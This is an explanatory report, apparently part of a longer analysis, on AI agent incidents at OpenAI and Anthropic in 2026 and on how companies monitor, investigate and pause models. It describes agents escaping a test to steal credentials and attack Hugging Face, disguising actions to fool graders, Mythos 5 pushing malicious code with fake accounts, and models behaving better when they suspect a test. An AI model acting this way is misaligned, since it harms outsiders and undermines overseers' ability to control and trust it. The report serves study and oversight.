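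This rule still depends on a person or software classifying the alert correctly. The June alert might have counted as a violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's example of the most severe kind. It might also have been classified as routine noise from a hacking test, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

Staff also need a reliable way to stop a model. After the breach, OpenAI took days to find everything that was running. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the company's 35-second halt system addresses this by tracking every research job that uses a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that jobs involving agents need an approved safety case, and that the rest of a job's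 software may keep running after a halt but can get nothing more from the model. Any program an agent had already left on another company's computers would need a separate clean-up.

The timing condition gives a rough idea of what these rules could have prevented. The 30-minute limits for alerting and deciding, plus the 35-second halt, add up to just over an hour, assuming the monitors detect the activity as soon as it starts. For 19 July, when an alert already existed, only the time for the decision and the halt counts.

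| Interval in July 2026 | Time available | Actual response | Limit under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| From internet access on 8 July to the first theft from Hugging Face | 76 hours | None | 1 hour |
| From the first theft to the sharing of stolen credentials with other agents | 26 minutes | None | 1 hour |
| From the alert on 19 July to the reading of 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours 34 minutes | 31 minutes |

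The new limits would be fast enough for the first and third intervals but not for the second. Once the agents had the credentials, they passed them on in less time than OpenAI allows just for issuing an alert. To prevent that kind of harm, an overseer has to respond to the escape, before any theft. Later damage at Hugging Face built up more slowly. Agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one of its machines to controlling parts of several clusters, so a response after an hour would still have prevented most of that damage.

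In September, another OpenAI model got onto the internet. According to The Tribune, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That was far better than in July and well within the 30-minute target for an alert. However, the run did not stop automatically, and NDTV reported confusion over whether it should have. OpenAI paused some training afterwards and introduced Control Room in November. The new switch should make it quicker to stop a run, but people could still disagree about whether to stop it.

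The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall burden. If the share were half, monitoring would use about 10 percent of that total. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and it helps explain why OpenAI had once monitored only the work it thought most dangerous. Pressure to cut coverage may return if a year passes without another breach.

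This monitoring also depends on how much a model reveals. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that fell below the threshold

OpenAI had earlier made a wrong decision at a different point in the process. In June 2025 the company's automated tools and investigators identified a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

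The warning had reached people who could act on it. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI's standard at the time was to refer a user only when the user posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company concluded this account did not meet it. OpenAI detected the account about eight months before the harm, a far longer interval than the 46 days in the Hugging Face case.

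The word "imminent" fits poorly with the timing condition because it excludes threats that are still months away, when police, doctors or relatives would have the most time to help. The restriction has a reason, since violence that far off is much harder to predict. Many people write about violence in fiction or in anger and never hurt anyone. OpenAI also argued that unnecessary police visits can distress young people and their families and invade their privacy.

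Later in February, under pressure from the Canadian government, OpenAI relaxed the standard so that a user no longer had to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. It also promised a direct line of contact with Canadian police. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have referred the account under the new standard. It had also discovered that the user opened a second account after being banned, so the only restriction it imposed in 2025 had failed too.

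It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they judged the danger, or they might have just added it to their record of earlier concerns.

OpenAI could not simply apply its new rule for test runs to police referrals. It makes sense to pause an evaluation whenever staff cannot rule out a real problem, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time. But calling the police about every user whose intentions are uncertain would harm many innocent people. The old referral standard still seems to have been too strict, because it required signs of a developed plan from someone who had no reason to share one with a chatbot.

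## Investigating AI incidents afterwards: company reports, outside investigators and replayed tests

By the end of July 2026 OpenAI had shut down the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, but it still had to explain why its agents had attacked. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody can reliably determine the reason for an action by inspecting the finished model. Investigators instead use logs, the model's written reasoning and experiments.

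After the incidents of that summer, OpenAI and outside researchers each examined the company, and the UK's AI Security Institute replayed an incident of its own to see what would change the outcome. Each of the three methods provides different information about cause.

### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is a post-mortem that describes events from May to July, explains them and sets out planned repairs. OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to impossible tasks in the test, a model trained to be unusually persistent, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its assignment.

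The company also searched the written reasoning from millions of past training and test runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so. In one training run behind the main model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on.

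Only OpenAI could have produced this evidence, and it is probably the most useful part of the report, but it shows only a correlation. Probing may have increased because training rewarded it, or because the model was getting better at everything it tried. OpenAI could test which by training a second copy without the faulty exercises and comparing the two, but this would be expensive for a model of this size.

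In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That suggests the sparse instructions used in research tests contributed a good deal, but better instructions might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction might have left seven, and it took only one agent to find the first working credentials.

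The report explains the models' conduct in much more detail than the staff's. OpenAI left its handling of early warnings to a separate review, so readers learn which server failed and when, but not why responders let the test continue in June. The conditions behind the incident are each common enough that they will probably coincide again, although OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". By OpenAI's own account, all current frontier models sometimes reward hack (earn a reward without doing the task as intended), faulty tasks are hard to avoid in large training runs, and it had trained its models to be persistent.

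### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation appeared on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

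They had the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Nearly all of this dated from 7 to 13 July.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it. They also coordinated their work rather than just copying one another. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and some accepted experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. Although the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, they joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

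The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers within hours of setting up the board. The hundreds of agents that attacked another company mainly wanted information about the automated grader, which they believed would disqualify any agent that got its answer by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test never made that check.

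The reports also seem to conflict on whether agents falsified records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, with clear evidence that agents had disguised what they were running. OpenAI may mean only that agents never altered the logs once they were stored. The examples of disguise were small trials aimed at the grader rather than at people, and the preparations for them stayed visible. But the investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases, and both reports rely heavily on those transcripts.

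### Using an AI to read the logs

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the work to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors they could identify, such as overlooking falsified output from the agent that had started the message board. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts ranged from 20 percent to around 50 percent, depending on how broadly the investigators defined such interest.

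Ordinary errors are correctable. If an analyst finds $k$ cases and detects a share $s$ of all cases, the true number is about

$$N \approx \frac{k}{s}$$

With 96 cases found and a detection rate $s$ of 0.6, the true number would be about 160, or 12 percent of the transcripts. At 0.3 it would be 320, or 25 percent. People can estimate $s$ by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves, as long as they can recognise what the AI missed.

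Investigation is harder when the AI analyst resembles the model under investigation. Similar training may have taught both models to treat the same shortcuts as normal or accept the same excuses. The analyst would then be most likely to miss the conduct it was meant to find, and a second copy would probably miss it too. A model from another developer would be a better choice, though it might share some blind spots because developers use overlapping methods.

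Anthropic had much the same difficulty in September. Claude models had reached the open internet four times during tests in which they were told they had no internet access. To look for further cases, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found nothing else of similar severity, but the reliability of that result depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

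### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs worked. The investigation therefore doesn't provide an independent view of the missed warnings.

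OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. Wijk and colleagues say these cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

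Even with better terms, nobody could have put the main model back in the same situation and changed one condition at a time, because OpenAI had stopped running it. The transcripts also covered only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so it is hard to say what distinguished them from agents that never looked for the board. Only OpenAI had the data for that comparison.

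Critics object to the arrangement as a whole. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this kind of oversight is voluntary and that companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who in July called the system for protecting the public "deeply insufficient".

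The researchers had originally planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more evidence after their drafts pointed out what was missing. The company has offered less on the scope of the investigation, because it is reviewing its own handling of such incidents internally. The researchers consider the access an excellent precedent, and it was generous for a voluntary arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

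Both companies have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's first choice is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

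### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models can do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project to accept it. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

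Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. It might have made an honest mistake about where the exercise ended, or it might have carried on regardless of whether the person was real. A transcript can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce much the same text.

The institute could test it because, unlike the investigators at OpenAI, it could still run the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that started from the summary of earlier work Mythos 5 was using when it was about to submit the code. Models write such summaries on long tasks because they can hold only a limited amount of text. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They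 let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack when it resumed the task. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts.

The model could state the relevant fact when asked, but the fact made no difference to what it did, so an honest mistake is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue the task, regardless of the evidence. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding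 assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, although that was the correct year.

A direct prohibition worked much better than information. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 runs out of 25. The institute emphasises that three is still too many. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 is the largest effect of any change to Mythos 5's summary in these replays, and it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that fuller instructions matter.

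Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and had switched off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models have. Anthropic also replayed the incident with different models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs from one point in the transcript, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The situation was similar for each model, so the test conditions alone can't account for the attack.

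Both investigators had a stake in the findings, because the institute had built the unsafe test and Anthropic had built the model. But their interests differ, so the finding that Mythos 5 behaved worst is more credible because they agree on it. METR is to carry out a third review.

### When the model recognises the test

The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. In each, a model had a legitimate target and a chance to attack an unrelated outsider instead. Anthropic and OpenAI each developed two of the four models that attacked most often.

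| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
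| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so the zeros might not hold for a more capable model with the same inclinations.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute it to training.

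A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model attacks at rate $p$ when it doesn't recognise the test and never attacks when it does, and that it recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs. The observed rate is then

$$r = (1-a)\,p$$

If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency to attack as Mythos 5 ($p \approx 0.6$), it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5 percent of runs to produce the observed attack rate of 0.3 percent. That rate rests on a single attack in 300 runs, but even with a generous allowance for chance, it would have had to recognise the test in about 97 percent of runs. If it had recognised the test in 80 percent of runs, it would still have attacked in 12 percent. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, unless Mythos 5.1 recognised the test almost every time.

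It might have been, because models don't always write down what they suspect. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

If a model believes its surroundings are simulated, the test may instead exaggerate how badly it would behave in real life, because the model may attack more freely when it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, which makes its 32 percent figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such attacks as important evidence, since models also make this claim when it is false. OpenAI found the claim in 0.76 percent of its internal work with a coding agent.

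One weakness of the replays is that the institute used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify every model's responses, including Opus 5's own.

### METR's proposal and the air-accident model

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations like these to become routine. AI companies would log every incident in which an agent seriously went against its developers' or users' intentions, then investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead each investigation or at least review it closely. They would establish what the agent did and why, then try to trace the reasons to particular features of its training. This would require analysing training data and running the models involved, neither of which was possible in the six days at OpenAI.

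The argument for a standing system rests partly on the number of incidents already documented. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, for example by inventing results or escaping a test environment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and internal information. The report shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but its count can't be read as a rate because it depends on what the companies looked for and shared.

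Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into tens of thousands of cases in which models got past safeguards, mostly in internal tests and with no known tangible harm. Investigating 10,000 of these the way METR and Redwood did would take one person about 800 years of work. Only a few can be investigated that thoroughly, and at present the companies choose which ones. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

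Governments solved a similar problem in aviation by giving investigators legal powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents independently of the airlines and the regulator.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an investigation | By law | By agreement with the company |
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates |
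| Evidence | Can demand records and testimony, and take custody of wreckage and flight recorders | What OpenAI supplied |
| Testing | Can examine and test the parts involved | Could not run the main model |
| Publication | The board publishes its findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Repairs | Recommends, but cannot order | Outside the scope |

The NTSB still depends on industry knowledge. Manufacturers and airlines send experts to help establish the facts, but the board alone decides on the cause. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information from it, though injured people then have to prove the cause separately.

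Investigators of AI incidents would need something like a flight recorder. Some of OpenAI's agents experimented with disguising their actions, and the company erased part of the evidence when it rebuilt a server in July. Logs would therefore have to be out of the agents' reach, and companies would have to preserve a copy of the model after shutting it down. The United States has moved away from this kind of investigation in cybersecurity. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, which relied on voluntary cooperation, reviewed major security failures until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025.

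### Matching the repair to the cause

Several causes can contribute to one incident, and each calls for a different repair.

| Possible cause | Evidence that could establish it | Repair it suggests | What the repair leaves if other causes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in shared software | The company's server logs | Fix the flaw | Agents look for another way out |
| Impossible tasks | Comparing agents' conduct across all tasks | Remove those tasks | The model may react the same way to a customer's impossible request |
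| Habits that training rewarded | Retraining without the faulty exercises | Correct the rewards and retrain | New faulty exercises can teach new bad habits |
| Unclear limits | Replays with and without a prohibition | Stricter instructions | A few runs ignore them |
| Ignorance of who is real | Replays that add the missing facts | Tell the model more | Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs |

The institute could have spent months on the last repair, labelling real systems more clearly, and changed very little. That repair would have seemed sensible to anyone who had read only the Mythos 5 transcript, where the model repeatedly described its target as simulated.

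The disagreement over the Hugging Face agents' motive also affects which fix makes sense. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they already had the answers and wanted to fool a grader, that protection would achieve almost nothing, and it would make more sense to give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. Removing the impossible tasks helps in either case, so OpenAI could do that before the disagreement is settled.

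The right kind of monitoring also depends on the diagnosis. OpenAI responded in part by monitoring far more of its models' written reasoning, which works better for agents whose reasoning states that they are exceeding their task than for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed the model's conduct in an earlier incident, because the reasoning made the conduct look acceptable. A monitor that checks actions against a list of permitted targets would not depend on how the model justifies them. Asking the model separately whether anyone would be harmed might also help, but Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer only after the researchers had added several facts that it did not have in July.

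## Safety committees and training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Investigators can recommend that a company retrain a model or remove impossible tasks from its tests, but someone inside the company has to accept the cost and delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal bodies that review such decisions, though it is less clear whether those bodies can stop something the company's leaders want to do. OpenAI halted some of its work three times in 2026 and held back a finished model, but there is no public evidence that a committee forced its executives to do so.

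### Who can block a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's review begins with its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough to deal with risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

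The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The group cannot "filibuster", so leaders can go ahead without hearing from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to these rules.

Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* reported in December 2023 that OpenAI's board could overrule the chief executive and veto a release that management had approved. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that year.

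According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the four-person committee can halt a release, and its remit covers catastrophes as well as problems such as a chatbot that damages users' mental health. In late 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has used its power.

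The board's power over the chief executive may also be hard to use. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal were leaving the board. They had the legal authority to remove him but could not keep the company intact afterwards. But blocking one release is a much smaller step, and staff might well support it.

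OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its decisions in the safety reviews between the stages of research, internal use and public release "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body.

### Safety cases

These reviews rely partly on safety cases, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. A safety case for AI usually argues that the model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer check each assumption separately.

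In September 2026 one of OpenAI's safety cases failed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that the case had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A model did reach the internet, and the monitors raised an alert, but staff were slow to stop the run. OpenAI said the case covered detection but not the time people would take to decide and act.

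An omission like this can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers estimate a 1 percent chance that a model escapes and a 95 percent chance that monitoring detects the escape. The chance of an undetected escape is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. But if staff stop only half of the detected escapes in time, the chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is

$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.5) = 0.00525$$

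This is about 1 in 190, roughly ten times higher.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. That assessment is fair, but OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for research jobs that involve agents, so it depends on a method it considers unfinished.

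### The three pauses of 2026

OpenAI's three pauses differed mainly in how much work they stopped.

| | Halt to one model (disclosed 20 July) | August pause | September halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model got around restrictions during internal use | The Hugging Face breach; signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | A model in training reached the internet |
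| Who decided | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; Altman explained it publicly | Not disclosed |
| Scope | Staff use of one model built for long tasks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; some Astra work | Training, evaluation and use with tools for the most capable models |
| Length | Not disclosed | Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | 11 days by OpenAI's count |
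| Conditions for resuming | New tests, better monitoring and a replay of earlier failures | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming |
| Cost | Not disclosed | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work; no figure | No figure; OpenAI abandoned training of the model involved |
| Timing | After an incident | After one incident, but before any known incident involving Astra | After an incident |

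The first halt came some weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by working alone for a very long time. During limited use by staff, the model got around its restrictions and published results publicly on GitHub, although it had instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post but could not undo the release, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

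OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and replayed some of the failures with a monitor that followed whole sequences of actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, then restored limited access. This is a good example of in-flight escalation because OpenAI had deliberately started with a small group of users and could stop when its tests proved inadequate.

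The halt was narrow, however. OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since access had resumed. On the same day, its responders connected OpenAI models to the Hugging Face breach. Both statements could be true, because the first concerned one model in use by staff and the breach came from an evaluation. The safeguards OpenAI had built after the first failure did not cover the evaluation where the next one happened.

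OpenAI acted more broadly after the breach. It first paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's own framework. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* reported that OpenAI paused some internal development because of the finding.

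The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra jobs but let those that met its new security requirements continue, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. This may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI was uncertain about the model's abilities and had tightened its security. But OpenAI both sets the standard for ending such a halt and judges whether it has met that standard.

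Of the three pauses, August's comes closest to acting before harm. Altman presented it as a response to models improving faster than safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The finding about Astra did directly stop some work on Astra, but I doubt it would have led to such a wide pause without the breach a few weeks earlier.

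OpenAI says its September pause lasted 11 days, from the incident on the 20th to 1 October. But at first it stopped only the affected training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates the decision on a wider halt to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. If that date is right, the wider halt lasted about six days, and OpenAI's other advanced models could have kept training for five days after the company learned of a gap in its network controls.

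The timing also makes it hard to separate caution from public pressure. OpenAI blamed the gap in its controls, which was a good reason to stop, but it had known about that gap since the 20th. It did give up something tangible by deciding not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour (*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, 2026).

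### A model held back from release

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

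This is the best evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a release. In April 2025 managers had overruled testers who thought a ChatGPT update felt wrong. This time the concerns prevailed, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company would presumably have liked to show a new model.

The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than usual because GPT-6 Astra had only just come out. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had already strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Executives may also have agreed with the researchers from the start. A harder test would be a release that the chief executive wanted and the board's committee opposed.

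### Anthropic's trust and its changing policy

Anthropic instead limits its leaders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees' lack of a financial stake removes one obvious conflict of interest, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. The trust's main power is to choose directors, so it doesn't approve each model.

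Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for individual models and ties safeguards to what a model can do. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes that the 2025 version provided for escalating high-risk cases to the board and the trust. For models with certain advanced abilities, Anthropic also had to produce something close to a safety case, setting out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

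When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not, arguing that a pause by one careful company might leave less careful ones in the lead. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed.

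The argument is reasonable, but the old commitment was the part of the policy most likely to make Anthropic's leaders stop when they didn't want to. A risk report gives outsiders more to criticise, but leaders can publish a worrying one and still continue.

OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions would keep standards from collapsing completely but still allow them to decline gradually.

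### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frontier safety policies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs those decisions. Governance includes board oversight, audit, internal bodies that can challenge management, and transparency.

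Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion:

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_i w_i \max_j s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is company $j$'s score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. If one company scored 80 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0 and 80, each would average 40, but the ceiling would be 80. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median.

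The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the ceiling was 75. A company could improve a lot by copying commitments its competitors have already made, without waiting for new research. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many policies also left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework specifies this, but gives the decision to the chief executive.

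Companies with low scores may still have these arrangements, because the study assessed written commitments. A company with a good internal auditor it never mentioned would score zero. The scoring involved judgement, and the criteria follow a framework that some of the same people at SaferAI, a research group, had helped write. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 changes, though Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

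### Two resignations

Some employees concluded that they could do more by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning when inviting colleagues to a private briefing. It also reports that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had been working with Coxon, who had told Fox News that no third parties were involved. This affects Coxon's credibility but, as RedState acknowledges, does not show that the predictions are wrong.

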